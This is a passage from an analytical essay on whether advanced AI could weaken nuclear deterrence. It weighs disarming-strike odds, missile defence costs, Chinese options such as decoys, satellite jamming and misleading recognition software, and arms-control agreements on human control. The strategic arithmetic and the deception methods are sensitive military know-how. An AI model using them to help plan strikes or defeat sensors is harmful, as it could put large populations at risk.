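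He adds that greater accuracy would make leaders more willing to consider such a strike. He estimates that a 0.3-kiloton warhead could destroy a silo if it landed within 10 to 15 metres, which might limit deaths from the strike to tens of thousands. A 1986 study estimated that fallout alone from an attack on American silos with 500-kiloton warheads would kill between 2.2 and 14.9 million people.

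The argument depends on its fifth step, missile defence, because each earlier step will miss some weapons. Pimpale thinks cheap ground-based interceptors could probably stop 20 missiles with 16 warheads each. He would add 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which he prices at about $20 billion. He doubts that even this could stop a fully intact arsenal, but it would only have to stop what the first strike missed.

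### If deterrence holds and if it fails

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) examines what would follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, if it did or did not undermine nuclear deterrence. Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, argue that if deterrence remains intact, the first state to build AGI will not rule the world, because it still could not invade a nuclear-armed rival. It could, however, win more proxy wars, in which nuclear threats are not credible. If the United States lost the race, it might be unable to stop China's expansion in the South China Sea but could still protect its own territory.

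If AGI does threaten deterrence, they expect weaker states to take desperate precautions. A government might let more officers order a launch, or build a system that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling it. It could also threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own soil and cause a nuclear winter, a severe global cooling that would harm the attacker too. Interceptors could not stop this, because the bombs would not need to be launched. Pimpale thinks bombs built to maximise fallout might also deter an attacker, although most of the fallout would land near the state that detonated them.

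Goldstein and Salib doubt that AGI would defeat nuclear arsenals. The weapons rely on old, simple technology and are not connected to any network, so hackers cannot reach them directly. The systems that carry launch orders might be more vulnerable. Goldstein and Salib base this on judgement and do not model any particular arsenal, so their essay is more useful on the consequences of a breakthrough than on its likelihood.

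### Winter-Levy and Lalwani's case against

Winter-Levy and Lalwani argued in their interview that a disarming strike must succeed almost perfectly on land, at sea and in the air within the same few minutes, so a single missed submarine could defeat it.

The attacker also can't rehearse, because practising against all of an enemy's submarines at once, or testing malicious software on its real command network, could look like the start of a war. Lalwani asked whether a president would believe, let alone act on, an AI system's output that located all of China's weapons with complete certainty.

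Third, they argue that the other side adapts, often with simple measures such as netting over roads or faster trucks. Killing a country's leaders may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines, for example, carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may order it. Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, including smuggling and Russia's nuclear torpedo, Poseidon. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon on the same side, for his argument that some countermeasures would defeat even AI far cleverer than people.

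Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that the windows of vulnerability Winter-Levy fears would be most dangerous if AI went from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. They still expect testing, bureaucracy and leaders' caution to slow it down, and they note that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union.

### How perfect must the strike be?

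The two sides disagree mainly about whether missile defence can make up for an imperfect strike. Suppose the attacker must prevent launch on warning, find every submarine, destroy every mobile launcher and catch the bombers on the ground. If it has an independent 90 per cent chance of doing each, it succeeds at all four only 66 per cent of the time, which supports Winter-Levy and Lalwani. If it also has a missile defence with a 90 per cent chance of stopping whatever survives, its overall chance rises to about 97 per cent. Without a defence, raising its chance at each task to 95 per cent would increase its overall chance only to 81 per cent.

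Pimpale is therefore right that a good defence would relax the need for perfection, but a leader would still be accepting about a one-in-30 chance of nuclear retaliation, based on numbers that nobody could confirm. The 90 per cent figure for the defence also depends on how many warheads it has to stop. A missed Chinese submarine might fire 12 warheads, and a missed Russian one about 64.

A state can rehearse the parts of a first strike more easily than the whole. Its navy can follow enemy submarines for years and check its own results, as the US Navy did in the Cold War, and it can fire interceptors at test targets. But it cannot practise carrying out every part in the same ten minutes, or against decoys that the enemy has kept secret. Better AI would not remove that problem, because a simulation contains only what its builders know about the enemy.

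### Could AI make the hardware cheap?

Pimpale supports his forecast with the financial accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and sales, legal and administrative work takes another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on production, including factory labour, materials and launch operations.

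If AI made all research and administration free but left production alone, an interceptor's cost would fall by a factor of two or three. To make an interceptor ten times cheaper, AI would also have to remove about 70 to 80 per cent of production costs. Pimpale thinks a company like SpaceX could already build the $70 million interceptor for a quarter of that price without AI. AI would then have to cut the price only sixfold to reach $3 million, but it would still also have to remove roughly half to two-thirds of production costs. He acknowledges that mass production relies on know-how that factory workers have never written down, which AI may be slow to learn.

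Ground-based interceptors are the more convincing part of his plan. If each carried ten kill vehicles, 210 of them would supply the 2,100 shots needed against 30 warheads with decoys. At his prices, the interceptors would cost about $630 million, plus up to $4.4 billion for silos at $21 million each. The defence would depend on software that could guide the kill vehicles and on the attacker's decoys being no better than those in the example, but it would not require a breakthrough in physics.

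Pimpale's cost estimate for the space layer is much harder to believe. He assumes each interceptor would cost about $200,000, including launch, which is 1/110 of the CBO's $22 million. He started from a 1988 official estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan for interceptors in orbit, of about $0.9 to $1.5 million each in today's money. He then guessed how far mass production and AI would reduce that cost. No country has deployed such a weapon, so there is no actual price to check his guess against.

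An enemy could also respond by building more missiles. Pimpale assumes that each extra missile fired from the same place at the same time takes another 10,000 interceptors to stop, which would cost $2 billion at his prices. The CBO's design implies 780 interceptors per extra missile, at about $17 billion. The troubled Sentinel programme costs about $350 million for each of its 400 missiles, silos included. If a first strike destroyed nine missiles in ten, the enemy would have to build ten, for $3.5 billion, to have one more to retaliate with. The extra defence would cost less than those ten missiles at Pimpale's prices, but about five times as much at the CBO's. Whether AI can make missile defence cheaper than the missiles it must stop therefore depends largely on the price of interceptors, which nobody yet knows.

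### Would rivals see the change coming?

Although software can improve in weeks, Pimpale expects a missile defence to take three to five years to build, even with advanced AI. His 100,000 interceptors would weigh about a tonne each. If a rocket could lift 100 tonnes, launching them would take 1,000 flights, or nearly one a day for three years. Replacing interceptors that fell out of orbit would take another 200 flights a year. The constellation would be about ten times the size of SpaceX's current Starlink network, so every government would notice it.

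Pimpale accepts this and notes that the Soviet Union built many more warheads in response to American missile defence in the 1980s. China has also built quickly, digging 320 silos since 2020. Pimpale estimates that a state could hide remote roads from satellites even faster, by covering them with cheap metal mesh and fabric within weeks or months. He argues that the leading state's AI would find a way round each countermeasure faster than the other side could invent a new one. But the next sensor on his list, a satellite that detects truck exhaust leaking through the mesh, would take years to design, build and launch, and the trucks would stay hidden in the meantime.

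Secrecy is more plausible for software, as Winter-Levy observed, and for sensors on satellites that appear to have another purpose. Pimpale thinks a state would gain most by covertly developing ways to find launchers, because its rival would not know that it needed the mesh, though some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect spies to make any such advantage short-lived. An attacker could therefore secretly become better at finding weapons well before it had a defence to intercept the ones its strike missed. Until then, it would need the near-perfect strike that Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider out of reach.

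### Which states each argument covers

Pimpale regards only the United States and China as possible attackers. He treats Russia as a target because it has no significant AI industry, and he mostly leaves out the smaller nuclear states. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mainly discuss American, Russian and Chinese forces. Their argument is much weaker for North Korea, which has no missile submarine at sea and perhaps ten missiles that can reach the United States.

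An American AI lead that endangered China might leave Russia fairly safe. After a surprise attack on today's forces, China might have one submarine at sea and one missile truck left, with about 15 warheads between them, if the submarine was armed and China had not launched its silo missiles. One or two of those warheads would get past the 44 interceptors the United States has now if China used no decoys, and about 13 would if each warhead had nine decoys. Russia could fire back about 94 warheads if the United States missed one submarine and a fifth of Russia's missile trucks had been away from base. About 70 of them would get past the same interceptors even if Russia used no decoys.

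China may be better placed to recover, however. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that if the United States led in AI, China would probably stay safe because it could use its own AI industry to repair its weaknesses. Russia has far more warheads but could not keep up, so its deterrent would give it time without a way to use it. Small nuclear states would be much easier to disarm. The essay is informal and offers no calculations, but it distinguishes how many weapons a state has today from how fast it can adapt. A sudden American breakthrough would threaten China more than Russia, while a gap that widened slowly over decades might threaten Russia more.

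NATO's treaty commits its members to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. A state planning to disarm the United States would therefore also have to consider the British and French submarines at sea, which carry about 120 warheads between them. Pimpale thinks it is very unclear whether Britain and France would retaliate on America's behalf, but an attacker could not safely ignore them.

### If China had the lead

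Pimpale estimates that the United States is about seven months ahead in AI but says this could easily reverse. He thinks a longer race would favour China because it has more industrial capacity. Since mass production is the slowest part of his plan, China might also turn a lead of the same size into hardware sooner than the United States could.

China would start much further behind in other respects. The United States has no truck-mounted missiles for China to hunt, but China has too few warheads today to attack even the American silos. It would also have to find about seven American submarines at sea at the same time. If it found none, they could fire about 450 warheads. A defence of 1,000 interceptors with today's American hit rate would let about 80 of those warheads through, even if the submarines' missiles carried no decoys.

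## What China can do and what the United States can do

China's main problem is that too few of its weapons might survive a first strike. The United States can already count on its submarines to survive one, so its choices matter mostly for how China and Russia respond. Many steps that would make one side safer would also make the other feel less safe.

### China's options

The times in this table are rough judgements, except that crews in one exercise fitted warheads on the fifth day.

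| Option | Time needed | Main cost | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disperse launchers earlier | Hours to days | Wear on trucks and crews | Looks like preparation for an attack |
| Keep warheads on missiles | Days | Leaders give up some control | More risk of an accident or unauthorised launch |
| Build decoys and mislead software | Months | Low | American analysts may overestimate the force |
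| Jam or attack satellites | Minutes, once the equipment is ready | Unknown | Could look like the start of a nuclear attack |
| Build more warheads | Years | Reactors and reprocessing plants | Encourages the United States to deploy more |
| Build evasive weapons | Years | Long and expensive testing | Makes American warning less reliable |

The first two options work best together. In April 2026 China told the conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty that its forces normally keep a "moderate level of alert", which Kristensen and colleagues think might mean that a few units have warheads fitted or stored nearby. If China kept 14 launchers hidden at all times, about nine would survive a surprise attack, as in the earlier example. With warheads on board, those nine could retaliate without a delivery from a depot that the attacker had probably hit. But 14 crews would be driving usable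 nuclear weapons around, which Xi may not accept while he is purging senior officers.

### The plutonium limit

The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimated in 2023 that China had about 2.9 tonnes of plutonium for weapons. Kristensen and colleagues think China's existing material could support about 1,000 warheads, which implies about 2.9 kg of plutonium each. To build another 1,000 by 2035, China would have to produce more material.

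China reportedly stopped making weapon-grade plutonium in the mid-1980s. Its most likely new source is a pair of fast-breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume, at Xiapu on the south-east coast. By some estimates, the pair could produce over 330 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 110 warheads at 2.9 kg each. The first reactor began running at low power in 2023, but by early 2026 outsiders could not tell whether it was generating electricity. China also needs plants to extract the plutonium from spent fuel, and it does not expect to finish the third until the early 2030s. China says the reactors are civilian, and some experts call breeders a very inefficient way to make weapons material.

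More warheads would help China's second strike only if they were on weapons likely to survive an attack. They would add little on silo missiles, unless China launched before the attack landed, but more on submarines. A Type 094 submarine with three warheads on each of its 12 missiles would carry 36 warheads instead of 12, although an attacker would still have to find only one boat.

A larger Chinese arsenal could have opposite effects on a crisis. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that it could make Chinese leaders less worried about losing their weapons and so less likely to overreact. But *La corsa della Cina alle armi nucleari e il ruolo dell'IA* (2026), a report by the Italian news agency AGI, describes Chinese military writings about a "nuclear shield" for an invasion of Taiwan. In older writings the shield was meant to deter American nuclear use, while in newer ones it is also meant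 to deter the United States from intervening with conventional forces.

### Weapons that evade defences

In July 2021 China tested a weapon that travelled around the world before releasing a glide vehicle, which manoeuvres through the atmosphere instead of following a predictable arc. According to the Pentagon, the weapon flew about 40,000 km in more than 100 minutes and came close to its target. This type of weapon, called a fractional orbital bombardment system, could approach the United States from the south, while American long-range interceptors are in Alaska and California.

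These weapons help only after launch, since a glide vehicle in a garage is as easy to destroy as any other warhead. For now, decoys would do much of the same job for less money. In the earlier example, 28 of 30 warheads got past today's 44 American interceptors when each warhead had nine good decoys. Evasive weapons would become more valuable if the United States put thousands of interceptors in orbit, because those could attack missiles before they released decoys. China's Rocket Force is studying how AI could help its ballistic and hypersonic missiles get through defences, according to Clubic.

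The United States might get little warning of where and when an orbiting weapon would come down. China may want the weapon only for retaliation, but American planners would have to consider that China could use it in a first strike on command posts.

### Decoys and misleading the software

AI helps both the side that searches and the side that hides. The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) treats hiding versus finding as one of the four competitions. One of its recommendations is that the American armed forces use AI for deception, which makes sense only if deception can still defeat AI-assisted search.

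China's army is training to deceive enemy AI. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that soldiers learn to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that enemy software misidentifies them. They also practise feeding false data to an opponent and flooding its computers with noise. Changing a missile truck's outline, proportions or shadow can make software mislabel it even when a person would still recognise it.

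Generative AI adds another method of deception. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) describes its use to create false radar, heat and sound signatures for other machines to detect. An older War on the Rocks article on automated deception planners, which it called "fog of war machines", pointed out that software needs examples of real signals to recognise false ones. A defender could therefore plant signs of fakery in its genuine radio traffic, and the attacker might then dismiss a real launcher as a decoy.

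In the earlier example of 136 dispersed launchers, deception that cut the attacker's chance of detection from 60 to 30 per cent at each stage would leave as many launchers surviving as building about 166 more would.

Decoys would also use up the attacker's warheads. At the 60 per cent rates, the attacker would find about 114 launchers and need 228 warheads to aim two at each. If China added two equally convincing decoys per launcher, the attacker would find about 343 objects and need 686 warheads. The United States would have only about 650 missile warheads available to use against China if it kept half in reserve against Russia.

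These benefits would be hard to achieve. China cannot test its tricks against the software the United States would use. A painted pattern that works against a camera may have no effect on radar. Software that compares images over months could also detect that a decoy never receives fuel or guards, so a convincing decoy needs a convoy and a crew. And if American analysts counted the decoys as real, the United States would have a reason to deploy more warheads.

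### Blinding the satellites

China could also interfere with the sensors. It has destroyed a satellite in orbit, and American intelligence agencies said in 2025 that it has weapons meant for use against American and allied satellites. Jamming is less drastic because it leaves no debris and China can stop it when the crisis ends.

China could interrupt tracking by interfering with only some of the satellites. If it jammed four of the 21 radar satellites in Li's example, a given place would be unwatched for nearly a fifth of the time. A truck moving at 40 km/h could cover almost nine kilometres in each 13-minute gap. Large commercial fleets make this harder, because China would have to interfere with far more satellites to create the same gaps.

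Attacking satellites is dangerous because it could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. American commanders might not know at first whether a satellite had failed or been attacked, and they would have to consider that China wanted to blind them before launching. China has only a few early-warning satellites and could interpret the loss of one the same way.

### America's quickest option: more warheads

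New START expired on 5 February 2026. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, but counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year. Trump at first said this sounded like a good idea, but on the day the treaty expired he called for a new one instead, according to TWZ's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*.

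Both countries can now load stored warheads onto weapons they already have, which is called uploading. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox 2026), a Union of Concerned Scientists report, estimates how many warheads each could add. It uses 2025 estimates of both arsenals, so the Russian figures differ slightly from those given earlier.

| Force | Time needed | US warheads, now and maximum | Russian warheads, now and maximum |
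|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Weeks | 300 → 780 | 200 → 586 |
| Submarines | Months (about six for the United States) | 970 → 1,920 | 640 → 992 |
| Land-based missiles | Years | 400 → 800 | 878 → 1,254 |
| Total | | 1,670 → 3,500 | 1,718 → 2,832 |

Uploading more warheads onto existing missiles and bombers would do little to help American forces survive an attack. Full loading would roughly double the warheads on submarines at sea, to about 960, but an attacker would have no more submarines to find. It could also increase losses at bomber bases, where six attacking warheads could then destroy 780 American ones instead of 300. Knox considers adding warheads to silo missiles the most dangerous step, because it would increase the pressure on a president to launch them on warning.

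The effect on China would be much larger. Bombarding all 136 moving launchers in Li's higher figure would take 2,176 warheads, more than the United States has deployed today. Fully loaded American missiles would carry about 2,720, but the United States would still need nearly all its submarines at sea and would have few warheads left for Russia. Even so, uploading would weaken one of China's main protections, the number of warheads an attacker must use.

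Uploading stored warheads would also use up the American reserve. The United States plans to make 80 plutonium cores a year for new warheads, but Knox reports that it will miss its 2030 deadline. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in February 2026 that Russia would hold its numbers steady if the United States did, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. However, the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* predicts that without inspections, both countries will assume the worst about each other's plans.

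### Protecting bombers and silos

The United States could strengthen its own second strike by protecting the weapons that are easiest to destroy. RAND's *Passive Defenses in Major War* (2025) makes a general case for using passive defences, the modern equivalents of castle walls, to deter war between major powers. Shelters could protect bombers from small drones like the ones Ukraine used against Russia, but not from a nuclear warhead. To protect them against nuclear attack, the United States would have to spread them out. Dividing its 60 or so nuclear-capable bombers among 20 airfields would mean an attacker needed 40 warheads instead of six.

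Short-range interceptors could protect some silos. If Russia aimed two warheads at every American silo, the United States could secretly choose 50 silos to defend and fire two interceptors at each warhead approaching them. At the 55 per cent hit rate assumed for today's long-range interceptors, those 200 interceptors would save about 33 of the 50 silos. Without interceptors, almost none of the 50 would survive. Silo defence can therefore be useful at hit rates too low for defending cities, which requires stopping nearly every warhead.

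China would gain more from this kind of defence than the United States would. Thirty-three surviving missiles would add little to the hundreds of warheads on American submarines, but they would be more than China could expect to have left after a surprise attack today.

### Chips, data and what China's military wants

Trump said in September 2026 that the United States led China in AI by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was probably "many years behind" in chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the most advanced AI chip that China can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier model, the H200. On 16 November, the United States tightened its rules on Chinese firms renting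 computing power in overseas data centres.

The US lead in chips probably matters less for finding missile trucks than for other military uses. Software that picks out vehicles needs far less computing power than a leading language model, and both countries can build it. Recent images of the right place are harder to get. More computing power would help to analyse images of a whole country every hour, combine them with intercepted messages, and design new sensors and interceptors.

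The clearest public evidence of what China's military wants from AI comes from its tenders, the documents in which it invites companies to bid for work. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, analysed more than 9,000 AI-related tenders from 2023 and 2024. Several kinds bear on nuclear forces:

- **Submarines.** Many tenders sought AI that could recognise submarines from sonar data. Others asked for predictions of underwater temperature and saltiness, which affect how far sound travels.
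- **Satellites.** The military wanted algorithms to work out a satellite's orbit precisely, to watch satellites in high orbits from low ones, and to detect and interfere with satellite communications.
- **Targets on land.** Tenders asked for software that could combine radar images, photographs and video to recognise targets, and for tools to see through camouflage.
- **Decisions.** Some sought systems that would predict world events or help commanders plan. Chinese leaders hope such tools will make up for weaknesses among their officers.

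Most of the projects had small budgets, and many had only three to six months to deliver, which suggests they were experiments. Probasco and colleagues could not tell which projects produced anything the military adopted, and they had no access to classified tenders. They found that the military was looking for advanced American-designed chips.

These tenders suggest preparation for a war over Taiwan more than for a disarming strike on the United States. Better sonar, for example, would mainly help China find American attack submarines near its coast, not the missile submarines far away.

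The satellite work could threaten the American force more directly. American missile-warning satellites sit in high orbits, and blinding them would make it harder for the United States to launch its silo missiles before incoming warheads hit them. American submarines could still retaliate. AI therefore seems likely to help China protect its own deterrent more than it helps China threaten America's, at least with the sensors China has now.

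Chinese military writers also see risks in depending on AI. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles and finds growing recognition that connecting AI systems could create weaknesses an enemy could exploit. As China gets better at fooling American software, its officers also learn more about how an enemy might fool theirs.

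### What the leaders agreed

In November 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden met in Lima and affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes the White House statement and reports that the official Chinese summary made the same point. The two leaders also agreed to develop military AI prudently. According to the New York Times review summarised by 聯合新聞網, no formal talks on the subject followed.

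Xi and Trump agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, and hold a dialogue on AI in November. Trump also said that the United States would not put "brakes" on its own AI.

The US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and reports of what they agreed seem to conflict. According to a New York Times review, they did not discuss AI in nuclear weapons, but Bessent called an understanding on military AI one of the trip's main achievements.

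Most of the conflict arises because the two accounts describe different meetings. The New York Times was describing the three-way summit with Putin, while Bessent was describing what Trump and Xi had agreed between themselves. At the three-way summit, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A Chinese report, City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*, does not mention AI either.

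Accounts of the Trump–Xi talks differ in their wording. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that "no major military operation" should start without a human involved. The second version would allow machines to start smaller strikes on their own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's state news agency, Xinhua, as reporting only that Xi urged both countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Neither account mentions nuclear weapons, so the 2024 statement remains the clearest on that point.

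### Why human control does not protect a second strike

A disarming strike could comply with all of these promises to keep launch decisions under human control. AI could find the launchers, track them to their hiding places, assign a warhead to each and estimate how many would survive. A president could then read the estimate and order the strike. Human control guards against a machine starting a nuclear war, but it doesn't address China's main fear, which is that AI will make leaders more willing to order a first strike.

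Human control over launch decisions also would not prevent countries from tracking each other's nuclear forces in peacetime or attacking them with conventional weapons. Chinese officials have said privately that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if conventional weapons hit its nuclear forces, according to Kristensen and colleagues. AI that made missile trucks easier to hit with conventional weapons could therefore lead to nuclear war, even if a person approved every strike.

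An agreement that addressed targeting would have to limit what each side can see, hit or intercept. Several measures could do part of this:

- **Warhead limits.** Knox wants the United States and Russia to keep to the New START limits while they negotiate. This would also help China, because an attacker with fewer warheads can bombard fewer possible hiding places.
- **Limits on interceptors in orbit.** Other governments could count them with telescopes and radar.
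- **Protected systems.** Governments could promise not to attack one another's warning satellites or hack nuclear command networks. They could not easily check the promise about hacking.
- **Distance from submarines.** American submarines could stop following Chinese missile boats, though China would struggle to confirm that they had.
- **Talks on AI decision tools.** Probasco and colleagues think binding commitments unlikely but hope that talks could produce minimum technical standards.

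A limit on the recognition software itself would be nearly impossible to verify. The same program can look for missile trucks, tanks or flooded roads, and a government can copy it in seconds.

### Why each side resists limits

China gives its smaller arsenal as the reason for refusing numerical limits. A foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said in February 2026 that its forces were "not at all on the same scale" as the American and Russian ones, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*. The gap is large enough that an equal limit of 1,550 deployed warheads would not restrict China for years, while a limit low enough to do so would first require deep American and Russian cuts. China claimed in a November 2025 policy paper that it keeps its forces "at the minimum level required for national security", but it has never defined that minimum.

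China may also have an unstated reason. New START included on-site inspections and notifications, which suited two countries with arsenals so large that counting them did not threaten either side's ability to retaliate. China's mobile force still relies partly on an attacker's uncertainty about whether a first strike would destroy it. An exact count would reduce that uncertainty, and AI would make each disclosed location more useful to an attacker.

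China wants limits on American programmes. Its May 2025 statement with Russia against Golden Dome also objected to weapons in space and "left-of-launch" methods, which aim to stop missiles before they leave the ground, according to ECNS's *China, Russia urge nuclear-weapon states to abandon Cold War mentality* (2025). China's own tenders for tracking satellites make its objection to weapons in space less convincing.

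The United States has different reasons for resisting limits on sensors and defences. The satellites and software that could find Chinese launchers also look for North Korean and Iranian ones, guide conventional forces and warn of attack. Giving them up would weaken the United States far more than China, whose own sensors could not threaten most American warheads. Many American planners also value damage limitation and do not want to guarantee that Chinese retaliation would succeed. Trump's reason for not sharing AI technology was that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

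Washington wants to cap China's warheads, while Beijing wants to restrict American missile defences and American means of destroying missiles before launch. A trade might start with things both sides can count from a distance, such as Chinese silos and American interceptors in orbit. China would have to accept its first limit on nuclear forces and the United States would have to accept one on Golden Dome, but neither has offered to.
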